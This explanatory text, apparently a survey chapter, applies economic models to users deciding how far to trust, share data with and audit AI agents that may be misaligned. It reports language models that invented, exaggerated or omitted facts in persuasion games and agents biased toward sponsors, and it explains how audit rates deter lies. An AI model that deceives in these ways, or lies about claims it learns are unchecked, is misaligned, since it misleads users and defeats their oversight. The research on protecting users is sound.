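A user may have no track record for an agent and not know which way it is biased, so she cannot correct its reports by subtracting a fixed amount, as she could if it always added 0.08. She may still be able to estimate the probability, α, that the agent is aligned, meaning that it reports truthfully in her interest. A cautious user can combine α with the assumption that a misaligned agent will harm her as much as advice can.

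### How much alignment makes advice worth having

Suppose the user has to guess whether a contract is safe to sign, both answers are equally likely, and the agent knows which is right. In the worst case, a misaligned agent always gives the wrong answer, so a user who follows the advice is right with probability α, the probability that the agent is aligned. If she ignores the advice, she is right half the time, so she should follow it if α is above 1/2.

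The user cannot gain by doing the opposite of what a probably misaligned agent recommends, because the agent's worst-case behavior depends on how she responds to its advice. If she reverses every answer, a misaligned agent harms her most by telling the truth, and she is then always wrong.

The threshold can be much lower when there are more possible answers. If one of ten funds is the best and she has no idea which, a random pick is right 10 per cent of the time, while the agent's recommendation is right with probability α. She should follow it even if α is only 0.15. With N equally likely states, the threshold is 1/N. A misaligned agent could make the recommendations worthless only if it reduced their chance of being right to 1/N, and it cannot reduce that chance below α because an aligned agent always names the best fund.

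Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, call this threshold minimal viable alignment. They prove that it lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the agent knows, provided that any change in the user's beliefs has some value to her. Without this condition, the threshold can exceed 1/2. Suppose the best of the ten funds earns her 1, one of the others is a fraud that costs her 3, and the rest, like cash, earn nothing. A misaligned agent will recommend the fraud, so following the agent yields α − 3(1 − α) on average, and she should keep her cash unless α is above 3/4.

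### The trust region

The user can also follow an agent part of the way. In Dworczak and Smolin's model she chooses a rule that fixes her response to every possible report, and she judges the rule by

α × (expected payoff if the agent reports truthfully) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff that false reports could cause)

They show that the best rule always amounts to choosing a trust region, a set of reports that she takes at face value and combines with her own information by Bayes' rule. If a report falls outside the region, she acts as if the agent had reported a belief on the region's edge, choosing the one that would lose her the least if the actual report were true. A larger region lets her gain more from an aligned agent but exposes her to more harm from a misaligned one.

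With two states, a report is a single probability and the trust region is an interval that contains the prior. Dworczak and Smolin's example is a doctor who must decide whether to order more tests for a patient who is equally likely to be sick or healthy. The doctor has her own evidence, and an AI system reads the X-ray. Each source is equally likely to yield any probability of illness between 0 and 1, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If α is 1/2 or less, the doctor should ignore the AI. Above that, the lower end of the interval is

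[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α)

and the upper end is 1 minus this number. At α = 0.75 the interval runs from 0.36 to 0.64. If the AI reports a 95 per cent chance of illness, the doctor treats this as 64 per cent. She then orders tests only if her own evidence, taken alone, puts the chance above 36 per cent. However confident the AI is, its report cannot settle the matter by itself.

If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the interval moves up, so the doctor accepts higher reports than before and becomes more sceptical of low ones, which could be falsely reassuring. Dworczak and Smolin compare their rule with current practice in medical imaging, where hospitals mostly use AI as a second reader or to decide which scans are urgent. They also cite evidence that wrong AI suggestions make even experienced radiologists less accurate.

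#### The savings decision

The same formula gives the trust region for the savings decision. A misaligned agent now pushes the user's investment as far from the best share x as it can, by reporting a high number when x is below 0.5 and a low one when x is above 0.5. The last two columns of the table weight the losses from aligned and misaligned agents by their probabilities.

| α | Reports taken at face value | Loss if aligned | Worst loss if misaligned | Weighted loss | Weighted loss if she believes every report |
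|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.292 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.060 | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.233 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.031 | 0.173 | 0.067 | 0.146 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.009 | 0.283 | 0.036 | 0.058 |

A user who ignores the agent loses 0.083. Believing every report does better than that only when α is above 6/7, so at α = 0.75 it does worse. With the trust region, her loss at α = 0.75 is still a fifth lower than if she ignored the agent.

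The threshold here is 1/2 even though x can take any value between 0 and 1. If α is 1/2 and a misaligned agent always reports 1 − x, a report of 0.9 means x is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The user has learned something about x, but the expected value of x is still 0.5, so her investment does not change.

#### Why she does not have to commit

Dworczak and Smolin show that even a user who thinks the agent is probably honest has no reason to invest more than 0.64 when it reports 0.95, because the cautious rule is also her best reply to a particular misaligned agent. At α = 0.75, reports above 0.64 come from aligned agents when x is above 0.64 and from misaligned agents when x is below 0.5. Over all these cases, x averages 0.64, which is what she invests. The misaligned agent spreads its false reports so that this average holds after each report above 0.64.

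So the user can follow the rule without committing to it in advance, as she would have to do with a threat not to buy unless she is 90 per cent sure. An agent with a constant, known bias can only convey ranges, but here the user takes moderate reports at face value and treats reports of 0.80 and 0.95 alike.

### Yes-or-no decisions

If the user has only two options and no information of her own, there is no moderate response to fall back on. Take the shop in which a product suits her with probability 0.3, and suppose that buying gains her 1 if it suits her and costs her 1 if it does not. An aligned agent recommends only suitable products. The worst misaligned agent recommends only unsuitable ones. Following the agent therefore yields

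0.3α − 0.7(1 − α) = α − 0.7

on average, compared with zero if she never buys. She should follow every recommendation if α is above 0.7 and none if it is below. Following only half of them would halve the expected gain or loss without changing its sign.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that this all-or-nothing answer holds for nearly every decision of this kind. Let G be the average gain from buying only when the agent's information favours it, and L the average loss from buying only when it does not. Here G is 0.3 and L is 0.7. The threshold is the larger of G and L, divided by their sum, so it is never below 1/2, however many states there are. It is high when one option is clearly better without advice, because following advice can then improve the decision only a little but make it much worse.

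The doctor also has only two options, but because she has her own evidence, she can let the AI's report decide doubtful cases and overrule it in clear ones.

### What to tell the agent

The models so far assume that the agent already has its information. Often the user has to supply it, by uploading medical records or giving the agent access to her inbox, and can choose what to share. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this choice for a risky treatment such as cardiac ablation, a procedure for irregular heartbeats. The payoff from treating a patient is 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and the payoff from leaving a patient untreated is 0.

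A user, such as a hospital, knows that 40 per cent of patients would benefit from treatment. The hospital gives the AI a new attribute that splits patients into two groups, containing 40 and 60 per cent of them, but doesn't know how the attribute relates to benefit. The AI reports how likely patients in each group are to benefit, and the hospital treats a group if the reported chance is at least one half.

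In the best case, the 40 per cent group consists of exactly the patients who benefit, and the AI reports this. The hospital treats them and earns 0.4 per patient in the population. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group benefits and that two thirds of the larger one do. This false report implies that 40 per cent of all patients benefit (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4), which matches the hospital's data. The hospital treats the 60 per cent who do not benefit and loses 0.6 per patient in the population. If it ignores the AI, it treats nobody and earns zero.

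If the user puts weight w on the best case and 1 − w on the worst, the value of relying on the AI is 0.4w − 0.6(1 − w), or w − 0.6. If the only alternative is to ignore the AI, relying on it is better when w is above 0.6.

#### Rare segments

Fudenberg and Liang show that the hospital can often do better by sharing an attribute that picks out a small part of the population. If the attribute singles out 10 per cent of patients, the AI can at most get the hospital to treat the wrong 10 per cent. It cannot claim that most of the other 90 per cent would benefit, because that would contradict the known total.

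This protection fails if the remaining group is too small. Once the attribute singles out 20 per cent, the AI can claim that all the beneficiaries are among the other 80 per cent. If that were true, half of that group would benefit, so the hospital would treat the whole group. The best compromise is therefore an attribute that singles out just under 20 per cent, which Fudenberg and Liang call the hedge point.

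| Attribute the AI receives | Best case | Worst case | Best choice when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | below 1/2 |
| Singles out just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/2 and 2/3 |
| Splits patients 40/60 | 0.4 | −0.6 | above 2/3 |

The hedge point exists only when between one third and two thirds of patients would benefit. Outside that range, the hospital should share the most useful attribute if w is above 1/2 and nothing if w is below 1/2.

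#### Inputs that can prove benefit but not harm

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) revises the model so that the user can fix the share of patients to be treated, leaving the AI to choose only which patients. If 40 per cent of patients would benefit and the quota is 40 per cent, the worst case is −0.4 instead of −0.6, and relying on the AI is worthwhile when w is above 1/2. The user can also limit how much the AI's inputs can reveal about a patient.

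In one example, 4/9 of patients benefit and w is 3/8. With unrestricted inputs and a quota of 4/9, the weighted payoff is (3/8)(4/9) − (5/8)(4/9) = −1/9, so the hospital would rather ignore the AI. Now suppose the hospital shares only inputs that leave every patient with at least a one-third chance of benefiting, and sets the quota at 1/6. In the best case, everyone treated benefits, and the payoff is 1/6. In the worst case, only a third of them benefit, and the payoff is −1/18. The weighted payoff rises to 1/36. The AI may be able to tell from these inputs that some patients are sure to benefit, but it can never tell that a patient is sure not to, so a misaligned AI cannot pick out the people whom treatment would harm.

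Fudenberg and Liang also ask which groups of patients a hospital should leave to the AI. In their example, 10 per cent of the oldest patients would benefit from treatment, 70 per cent of the middle-aged and about 44 per cent of the youngest. As the hospital gives more weight to the worst case, it should stop relying on the AI first for the oldest, then for the middle-aged and last for the youngest. Treating nobody works well for the oldest but poorly for the youngest, so the AI can help most where the share of patients known to benefit is close to half.

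### What the user knows and what the agent can fake

*Robust Trust* and *Friend or Foe* give different advice about disclosure because they assume different users. In *Robust Trust*, the doctor knows how often the AI should arrive at each probability, and she can combine its report with her own evidence. Dworczak and Smolin point out that disclosing that evidence to the AI is never her best choice. In *Friend or Foe*, the hospital does not know what the new attribute means, so it can gain from the AI only by sharing the attribute.

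The papers also differ in what a misaligned agent can report. In *Robust Trust*, it can send any report. In the 2025 version of *Friend or Foe*, its reports must match the known success rates, but it can still cause 60 per cent of patients to receive a useless treatment. A user who checks an agent's claims only against overall figures therefore has less protection than she may think.

The weight w is also not exactly the probability that the AI is aligned, because the best case requires a useful attribute as well as an aligned AI. Suppose the 40/60 attribute is equally likely to identify the beneficiaries perfectly or to be irrelevant. The hospital then gains 0.2 on average from an aligned AI and loses up to 0.36 from a misaligned one, so it needs an alignment probability of about 0.64 instead of 0.6.

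### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent can do the greatest possible harm only if it knows what would hurt the user most and aims for it. The agents in experiments so far have not behaved this way. Language models in the savings game mostly added their bias to the truth, and shopping assistants with a sponsor promoted the sponsor's products.

Dworczak and Smolin reply that their criterion gives the user a guarantee that holds for every form of misalignment, which she needs because she cannot rule out any particular output from an opaque system. They say the criterion does not express a belief that the agent is hostile. Fudenberg and Liang stress that an AI can be misaligned without being malicious, as long as its effective objective differs from the user's. This explains why harm does not require malice, but not why the harm should be as large as possible. In the 2025 version, they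 say that they focus on the extremes to get clean results, and they leave partial alignment to future work.

In the savings example, the guarantee increases the user's loss when the agent is only slightly biased. If the agent's only fault is that it adds 0.08 to the best share, a user who believes every report loses about 0.006. A user who applies the trust region for α = 0.9 loses about 0.012, because she also adjusts many reports that were nearly right. But against the most harmful agent, the trust region reduces her loss from 0.583 to 0.283.

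Knowing the direction of the bias also lowers the threshold for following advice. In the shop example, it falls from 70 per cent to the earlier 4/7, or 57 per cent, if a misaligned agent recommends everything. Assuming the worst case is therefore a poor way to model an agent that earns commission. The assumption makes more sense for an unfamiliar agent whose mistakes the user could not undo.

Choosing α, the probability that the agent is aligned, is at least as hard as choosing what to assume about misaligned agents. Dworczak and Smolin take α as known, but few users could say whether an agent is 60 or 75 per cent likely to be aligned. In the savings example, the trust region is almost three times as wide at 75 per cent as at 60. Experience with an agent helps only to a degree, because a hostile agent may behave well until the stakes are high.

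Herrmann, Chari and colleagues drop the worst-case assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025). Their user decides whether to delegate based on her expectations about the agent's values and the range of problems it can solve. They find that delegating every possible decision would require near-perfect alignment, but that delegating a particular type of problem can be rational even if the agent is moderately misaligned. This approach fits everyday use better, but unlike the worst-case approach, it requires the user to have an opinion about how the agent is misaligned.

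### Advisers whose clients may also ask an AI

People often take professional advice and then ask a chatbot for a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyses how this changes the first adviser's recommendation. The adviser, who may be a human expert or a company's AI system, can usually predict the chatbot's recommendation by asking it the same question, but does not know whether the client will consult the chatbot.

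In their model the client averages her own opinion with whatever advice she has received. Her own opinion μ has a weight of 1, the adviser's number has weight A and the chatbot's number s has weight P. She consults the chatbot with probability p. An adviser who wants her to end up at a target T should recommend

T + (T − μ)/A + Δ(T − s)

where

Δ = (1 + 1/A) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] and t = P/(1 + A)

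The second term offsets the client's own opinion, and the third offsets the chatbot's.

Suppose the adviser thinks the client should invest 0.6 of her savings, the client leans towards 0.5, and the chatbot recommends 0.4. The client invests the average of her own figure and the recommendations she receives. The adviser should recommend 0.70 if the client never consults the chatbot and 0.90 if she always does. She then invests 0.6 in both cases. If she consults it half the time, the best recommendation is about 0.76, and she invests 0.63 without the chatbot and 0.55 with it.

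An adviser who wants what is best for the client thus has a reason to recommend more than he thinks right. His incentive to offset the chatbot's advice grows as the client becomes more likely to consult it, but it is strongest when she trusts the chatbot moderately. If she barely trusts it, there is little to offset, and if she trusts it almost completely, nothing he recommends will change her mind.

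The adviser may also choose a target that serves himself or his firm. He can then use the same formula to neutralise a second opinion that might have protected the client. If she reveals whether she has asked a chatbot, she removes his uncertainty, which helps her if his target is the share that is best for her and hurts her if it is not. The model assumes that the client takes every recommendation as an honest, noisy estimate, so it leaves out one defence. A client who suspected exaggeration would discount the adviser's numbers, and he would then have to predict the discount as well.

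Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online experiment in which 69 participants forecast the outcomes of municipal tasks, received numerical advice labelled as coming from a company AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and then gave a final forecast. When participants saw advice from both AIs, they gave their initial forecast about a third of the weight in their final one. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some did not try and others tried but failed.

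The researchers also tested a crude form of counteraction, which would cancel the personal AI's error exactly if participants weighted both recommendations equally and ignored their own forecast. It reduced the average error of the final forecasts compared with unadjusted advice. Some error remained, as expected, since participants also gave weight to their own judgement. The adjustment was meant to make forecasts more accurate, so the result does not show how well people would resist an adviser who used it against them.

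## Checking what the agent says

A user who doubts an agent can ask for proof. Often the agent can withhold a document, such as a test report, but cannot forge one. It can likewise hide a capability but not fake one. When the agent could have shown proof, the user can also learn from its silence.

### Evidence the agent can withhold but not forge

Suppose a product is worth $20, $60 or $100 to the user, with equal probability. The agent wants her to pay as much as possible and has a test report that proves the true value. She pays what she expects the product to be worth.

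If the agent never showed the report, she would pay the average, $60. An agent with a $100 product would therefore show it. She would then know that a silent agent's product is worth $20 or $60, and she would pay $40, so an agent with a $60 product would show its report too. Only an agent with a $20 product would stay silent, so she pays $20 when the agent shows no report. Economists call this argument unravelling.

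*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a box. He may be vague about the number but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with his statement, so he gains nothing by being vague. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, provided anyone can verify his statements at no cost after the sale.

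Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several facts to report. He points out that this requires the buyer to be able to detect any withholding, which amounts to verifying the claim "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

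This second case resembles an agent that summarises more material than the user can read. Suppose it shows her the three best of ten hotel ratings, which are 9, 8 and 7 out of 10. If lower ratings are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 7, she should expect the other seven to average 3.5 and all ten to average 4.85, although the three she sees average 8.

### When silence is ambiguous

The argument breaks down if the user does not know what evidence the agent has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied this problem for company managers, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, works through a version with three possible values. Suppose the agent has a test report with probability q and cannot prove it when it has none. If only agents with a $20 product hide their reports, silence is worth

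[(q/3) × 20 + (1 − q) × 60] / [q/3 + (1 − q)]

At q = 0.75, the user values a silent agent's product at $40, because the agent is equally likely to have no report or a bad one. An agent with a $20 product therefore gains $20 by hiding its report, but an agent with a $60 product still does better by showing it. At q = 0.9, the user's valuation after silence falls to $30.

The products the user buys from silent agents are worth $40 on average, so she does not lose money overall. But she overpays for the bad ones, and agents with nothing to show receive too little. She can reduce the problem by finding out what the agent has seen. If a log of its searches shows that it opened the test report, she can treat its silence as a sign that the report was unfavorable.

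Proof may also be expensive or imprecise. If certification costs $25, an agent with a $60 product keeps only $35, so it prefers to stay silent if staying silent would earn it $40. If both $60 and $100 products can obtain the same certificate, the certificate shows only that the product is not the worst. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) notes that models with such partial evidence typically have many equilibria, depending on how the receiver would interpret messages that nobody sends.

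Finally, people may not draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. In the example, a user who still pays $60 when the agent is silent overpays by $40 for the worst product.

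### How often to check

If the agent can make false statements, the user has to check some of them. Suppose an undetected lie gains the agent G and a detected one costs it F, both compared with honesty. If she checks with probability p, and a check always exposes a lie, lying gains the agent (1 − p)G − pF on average. This is zero or less when

p ≥ G/(G + F)

With G = 10 and F = 40, the user can deter lying by checking 20 per cent of reports. With F = 10 she must check 50 per cent, and with F = 0 she must check every report. If a check catches a lie only half the time, she must check twice as many reports, which is 40 per cent in the first case. If it catches a lie less than a fifth of the time, even checking every report would not deter the agent in that case.

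In the savings example with b = 0.08, an agent that adds 0.08 to the best share gains 0.0064 if the user believes it. If she checks, she finds the best share and invests it, which leaves the agent no worse off than if it had been honest, so F is zero unless someone adds a penalty. With a penalty of 0.0256, four times the gain, checking one report in five would make honesty the agent's best policy. Checking at that rate would save the user the 0.0263 she loses in the best cheap-talk equilibrium, so it is worthwhile if each check reduces her payoff by less than about 0.13.

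#### What a penalty can mean for an AI agent

An AI agent usually has no money to lose, but its provider might lose a subscriber or have to pay a refund or a fine. Grossman suggests warranties, which here could be a promise to compensate users for false statements. Where quality is too hard to verify, the seller can guarantee against an easily observed event, such as a car breaking down. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites Chinese export fines of five to ten times the illicit turnover. If an offender gains the full turnover and pays only the fine when caught, inspecting 10 to 20 per cent of exports would be enough to deter offenders.

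In training, the developer can penalise the lies it detects by lowering the model's reward. This can change the model itself, but it works only if the model stays honest after training, when most users check less. Telling a finished model about a fine is less promising, because Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not work harder for outcomes they seemed to prefer. A user who consults an agent once and cannot penalise anyone should assume that F is close to zero.

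### The temptation to stop checking

A user who checks often enough to deter every lie never finds one, so she has a reason to stop. If she stops, the agent has a reason to lie again. When neither side can commit, the equilibrium has some lying and some checking.

Suppose a check costs c and an unchecked lie costs the user L. If a share r of reports are lies, a check saves her rL on average. She is willing to check some reports and skip others only if rL = c, so lies persist at a rate of

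r = c/L

If a check costs the user $2 and an unchecked lie costs her $50, 4 per cent of reports are lies in equilibrium. She checks 20 per cent of reports if the agent gains G = 10 from an unchecked lie and loses F = 40 when caught, and her average cost is $2 per report. If she could commit to checking 20 per cent, the agent would have no reason to lie, and her average cost would be $0.40.

If the user cannot commit in advance to how often they will check, a larger penalty does not reduce lying. When the penalty F rises from 40 to 90, the user checks 10 per cent of reports instead of 20, but 4 per cent of reports are still lies. Lowering the cost of a check to $0.50 reduces the share of lies to 1 per cent.

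The user can commit to checking by having software select reports at random and block any action on them until she has checked them. She could also pay an outside auditor in advance. But this deters lies only if the agent, or whoever trains it, knows about the policy or learns from its effects. Honest mistakes also give her a reason to keep checking. If each false report would cost her $50 and a check costs $2, checking is worthwhile when 4 per cent of reports are false. If 3 per cent contain honest errors, lies need to make up only another 1 per cent.

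### Which reports to check

The user does not have to check every kind of report equally often. If an agent earns a commission on a product but advises her against buying it, she has little reason to suspect a lie.

Research on costly state verification studies how to use checks when each one costs something. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, trace it to Townsend (1979), who modeled a planner that can check reports before allocating a resource and can also use payments. If a user can check before she acts, she can read the agent's report first and verify it only if a false report would lead her to a worse decision.

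Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study allocation without payments. The planner again checks claims before deciding, and can punish a false one by withholding the resource. Suppose five agents compete to manage a user's account, and each would have a 20 per cent chance of winning if all were honest. A false claim is certain to win unless the user checks it. If she checks winning claims with probability p, a liar's chance of winning is 1 − p, so she can deter lying by checking at least 80 per cent of them. She doesn't need to check losing claims.

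Dai and colleagues consider checks that come only after the winner has received the resource and can keep it. Their planner cannot impose fines, so it punishes false reports by changing how it treats the same agents in later rounds. It also does not know in advance how much the resource is usually worth to each agent. Even so, the total loss from giving the resource to the wrong agent stays bounded however many rounds there are. The expected number of checks grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 100 rounds to 10,000 only doubles this limit. The method requires agents that return and care about future rounds, so it helps little with a single purchase.

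#### Agents that coordinate on the worst equilibrium

Das and colleagues design audits for cases where many agents together choose the equilibrium that is worst for the principal. Suppose three kinds of claim pay $10, $20 and $30, and anyone caught making a false claim must pay $50. A claimant entitled to $10 who claims $20 gains $10 if nobody checks and loses $40 if someone does, so checking 20 per cent of $20 claims reduces the expected gain from lying to zero. The rate for $30 claims is 40 per cent, and $10 claims need no checking.

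At exactly these rates, claimants entitled to $10 do equally well by lying or telling the truth. In many models, they then tell the truth, but Das and colleagues assume they do whatever hurts the principal most, so the principal has to check slightly more often. This cautious assumption may be appropriate for AI agents, since thousands of copies of one AI model could all break a tie the same way.

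Tolerating some lies may be cheaper than deterring them all. With 100 claimants of each kind, deterring every lie takes about 60 checks. The principal could instead leave $20 claims almost unchecked and check just over 20 per cent of $30 claims, which takes about 20 checks. Everyone entitled to $10 would then claim $20, which would cost the principal an extra $1,000. This is cheaper overall only if each check costs more than $25.

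Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper check never leaves the principal worse off. In the earlier case, a higher penalty did not reduce lying. The result differs here because the principal commits to an audit policy. They also find that, under certain assumptions, a policy that adjusts to the reports received does no better than a fixed one.

### Language models with partly verifiable claims

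*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language models on MixTalk, a game in which the receiver can verify only some of the sender's claims. The sender promotes a job application, a medical insurance claim or a used car. It knows 12 or 24 facts about the case, half of them verifiable, and decides which to mention and whether to describe them truthfully. The receiver can make two to eight checks, depending on the version, and then estimates every fact.

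Each claim lowers the sender's payoff, and each check lowers the receiver's. If a conclusive check contradicts a claim, the sender receives a large penalty. Five models played both roles in 30 versions of the game, with 90 episodes for each pairing. The table shows averages for the games with 12 facts.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Receiver's accuracy | Receiver's checking costs |
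|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |

The receivers were almost equally accurate, and their payoffs differed mainly because some spent more on checks. GPT-4.1 mini was as accurate as GPT-5 mini but spent nearly four times as much on them. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers. Kimi and Gemini fit this pattern, but GPT-5 mini did well in both roles.

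Kimi did best as a sender in the small games by inventing and exaggerating facts. In the games with 24 facts, receivers caught its inventions more often, and Grok overtook it. Gemini left out much more than Kimi or Grok did, which made receivers more pessimistic and sceptical.

The researchers also varied how much the receiver could verify, with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When claims were free and the receiver could not check them, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. The receiver was most accurate in this version and least accurate when it could not check anything.

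Unravelling requires receivers to treat omissions as bad news. In the games with 24 facts, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini barely did so, and their estimates of omitted facts were close to the average they would have assumed without any message. This was not necessarily a mistake, because every claim lowered the sender's payoff, which gave it a reason to omit even favourable facts.

#### What improved the receiver's choices

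Mahmud and colleagues then tried to improve Grok as a receiver without retraining it. They took the best receiver from each episode and measured how often these receivers checked each kind of claim and how much they spent. They put these figures in Grok's prompt, along with a spending limit 25 per cent above the average.

In the games with 24 facts, Grok's checking costs fell by 18.7 per cent and its payoff rose by 6.5 per cent, without any loss of accuracy. In the smaller games, the changes were 3.1 and 0.8 per cent. Grok improved because the guidance led it to stop making checks that were not worth their cost. It did not become much better at recognising lies. The researchers reused the senders' original messages, but senders that knew Grok was checking less might have lied more.

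### Random checks on an agent's reasoning

An agent's explanation can also contain claims that someone can check. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), GPT-4.1 played both a trader, who proposed transactions, and a risk manager, who approved or rejected them. The trader supported each proposal with a short explanation and up to four checkable claims, such as its purpose and whether the risk was within the limit. The manager audited each proposal with a fixed probability, checking one to four of its claims. Each setting ran for 200 episodes, repeated five times.

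About half the proposals were close to the limit but within it. When the trader provided checkable claims, the manager approved more than 96 per cent of these borderline proposals at every audit rate. Without such claims, it approved about 9 per cent when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. The gap is partly due to the experiment's design, because Bańka and Chudziak instructed the manager to reject borderline proposals that came without checkable claims. They also did not test free-text explanations alone, so they cannot fully separate the benefit of checkable claims from that of more information.

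Their results do not establish their conclusion that the threat of random checks kept the trader honest. They tested three combinations of gain and penalty, each with an audit rate of 30 per cent, and the table applies the G/(G + F) rule to each.

| Gain from an approved violation | Penalty if caught | Audit rate needed | Approved proposals that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
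| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

Only the last combination had enough audits to deter a trader that cared only about its payoff, yet violations were rare in all three. The violation rate was also below 1 per cent without audits, so the low rates may reflect the model's tendency not to misreport rather than the effect of the audits.

Bańka and Chudziak also found that checking one random claim per audit worked about as well as checking all four. But none of the one-claim audits failed, so this is weak evidence of deterrence. If one of four claims is false, a one-claim audit finds it a quarter of the time. If 30 per cent of proposals are audited, the chance of detection is 7.5 per cent, and the penalty would have to be more than 12 times the gain to deter a lie. Checking all four claims would reduce the penalty needed to about 2.3 times the gain.

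### When a check is worth its cost

For a single decision, the user should check a claim if

probability of error × loss avoided > cost of checking

The probability should cover honest mistakes as well as lies. The loss avoided is what she can still save by learning the truth, so a check is usually worth more before she signs a contract than after. If a check might miss the error, she should also multiply by the chance of catching it. Suppose an agent recommends an insurance policy and makes four claims about it.

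| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Loss avoided | Expected saving | Cost of checking | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It covers her existing illness | 5% | $4,000 | $200 | $15 | Yes |
| She can cancel without a fee | 10% | $100 | $10 | $5 | Yes |
| It is the cheapest of five policies | 20% | $40 | $8 | $10 | No |
| The helpline is open on Sundays | 10% | $5 | $0.50 | $1 | No |

The first claim is the most important to check, although it is the least likely to be wrong. If she finds that the second claim is false, she should trust the others less. If she then raised her estimate of the chance that the third is wrong from 20 to 30 per cent, the expected saving from checking it would rise to $12, and that check would be worthwhile too.

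How long checking takes depends on who does it. The user may need an hour to read the policy herself, while a rival agent could search it in seconds but might make its own mistakes. A user who pays for work can apply the same rule to inspecting it.

If the agent or its provider can learn which claims the user never checks, it can lie about those safely. The user should therefore also check some of the smaller claims at random, even if the individual checks cost more than they save. If the agent gains $10 from each undetected lie and loses $40 for each detected one, she needs to check one in five to remove the expected gain from lying.

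## Asking several agents with different interests

A user who cannot check a claim can ask a second agent the same question. The second answer protects her against honest mistakes if the two agents make different ones. It protects her against a conflict of interest only if the second agent has a reason to reveal what the first would hide or exaggerate.

### Two agents and one number

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study two agents who both know the state and speak one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, the user gains nothing by consulting the second. Suppose one savings agent wants her to invest 0.08 more than the best share and another wants her to invest 0.12 more. If the first overstates the best share, the second will not correct it, because it wants an even larger investment. At best, the user loses 0.0263, the same as with the less biased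 agent alone.

She may do better if neither agent sees the other's answer. Suppose she invests the lower of the two numbers they report. If one agent reports the truth, the other gains nothing by reporting more, since she ignores the higher number. Reporting less would reduce an investment that the agent already considers too small, so it is an equilibrium for both agents to be honest.

This rule assumes that the agents know the best share exactly and think strategically. If each honest report has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower of the two is 0.056 too low on average. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly reported the truth plus their bias. Two such models with a bias of 0.08 would both report 0.58 when the best share is 0.50, and the user would mistake their agreement for confirmation.

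Krishna and Morgan find that when two advisers are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, because the second has a reason to correct the first. The advisers still don't reveal everything if each speaks only once, but full revelation becomes possible if the first can reply to the second.

The user cannot get the same benefit by averaging the agents' reports. Suppose agent A wants 0.08 more than the best share, agent B wants 0.08 less, and both know that she will invest the average of their numbers. Each exaggerates to offset the other until one of them reaches the end of the scale. If the best share is 0.70, A reports 1 and B reports 0.24, so she invests 0.62, which is what B wants. Over all possible values she loses about 0.006, much the same as if she had believed A alone.

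### Questions with more than one part

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that two advisers can reveal everything when a decision has several dimensions, even if their biases are large. Suppose the user must also decide what share of her investment to put in foreign stocks. Agent A wants her to invest too much but agrees with her about the foreign share. Agent B wants too large a foreign share but agrees with her about how much to invest. She can ask A only about the foreign share and B only about how much to invest.

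The method also works when both agents are biased on both questions. Suppose A wants both shares 0.1 too high, while B wants the investment share 0.1 too high and the foreign share 0.1 too low. A wants the difference between the two shares to be right, and B wants their sum to be right. If A reports a difference of 0.3 and B reports a sum of 0.9, the user can work out that the shares are 0.6 and 0.3. Neither agent can gain by lying, because each controls only the quantity on which it agrees with the user.

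She has to know the direction of each agent's bias to ask the right questions. If B also wanted both shares 0.1 too high, neither agent would report the sum honestly. The method may also fail near the ends of a scale, where some combinations of reports are impossible.

### Competition over what to disclose

Competition can also make agents disclose more when each commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. In the earlier shop example, the user buys if her posterior is at least 0.5, and an agent that wants a sale can get her to buy 60 per cent of the time by recommending some unsuitable products.

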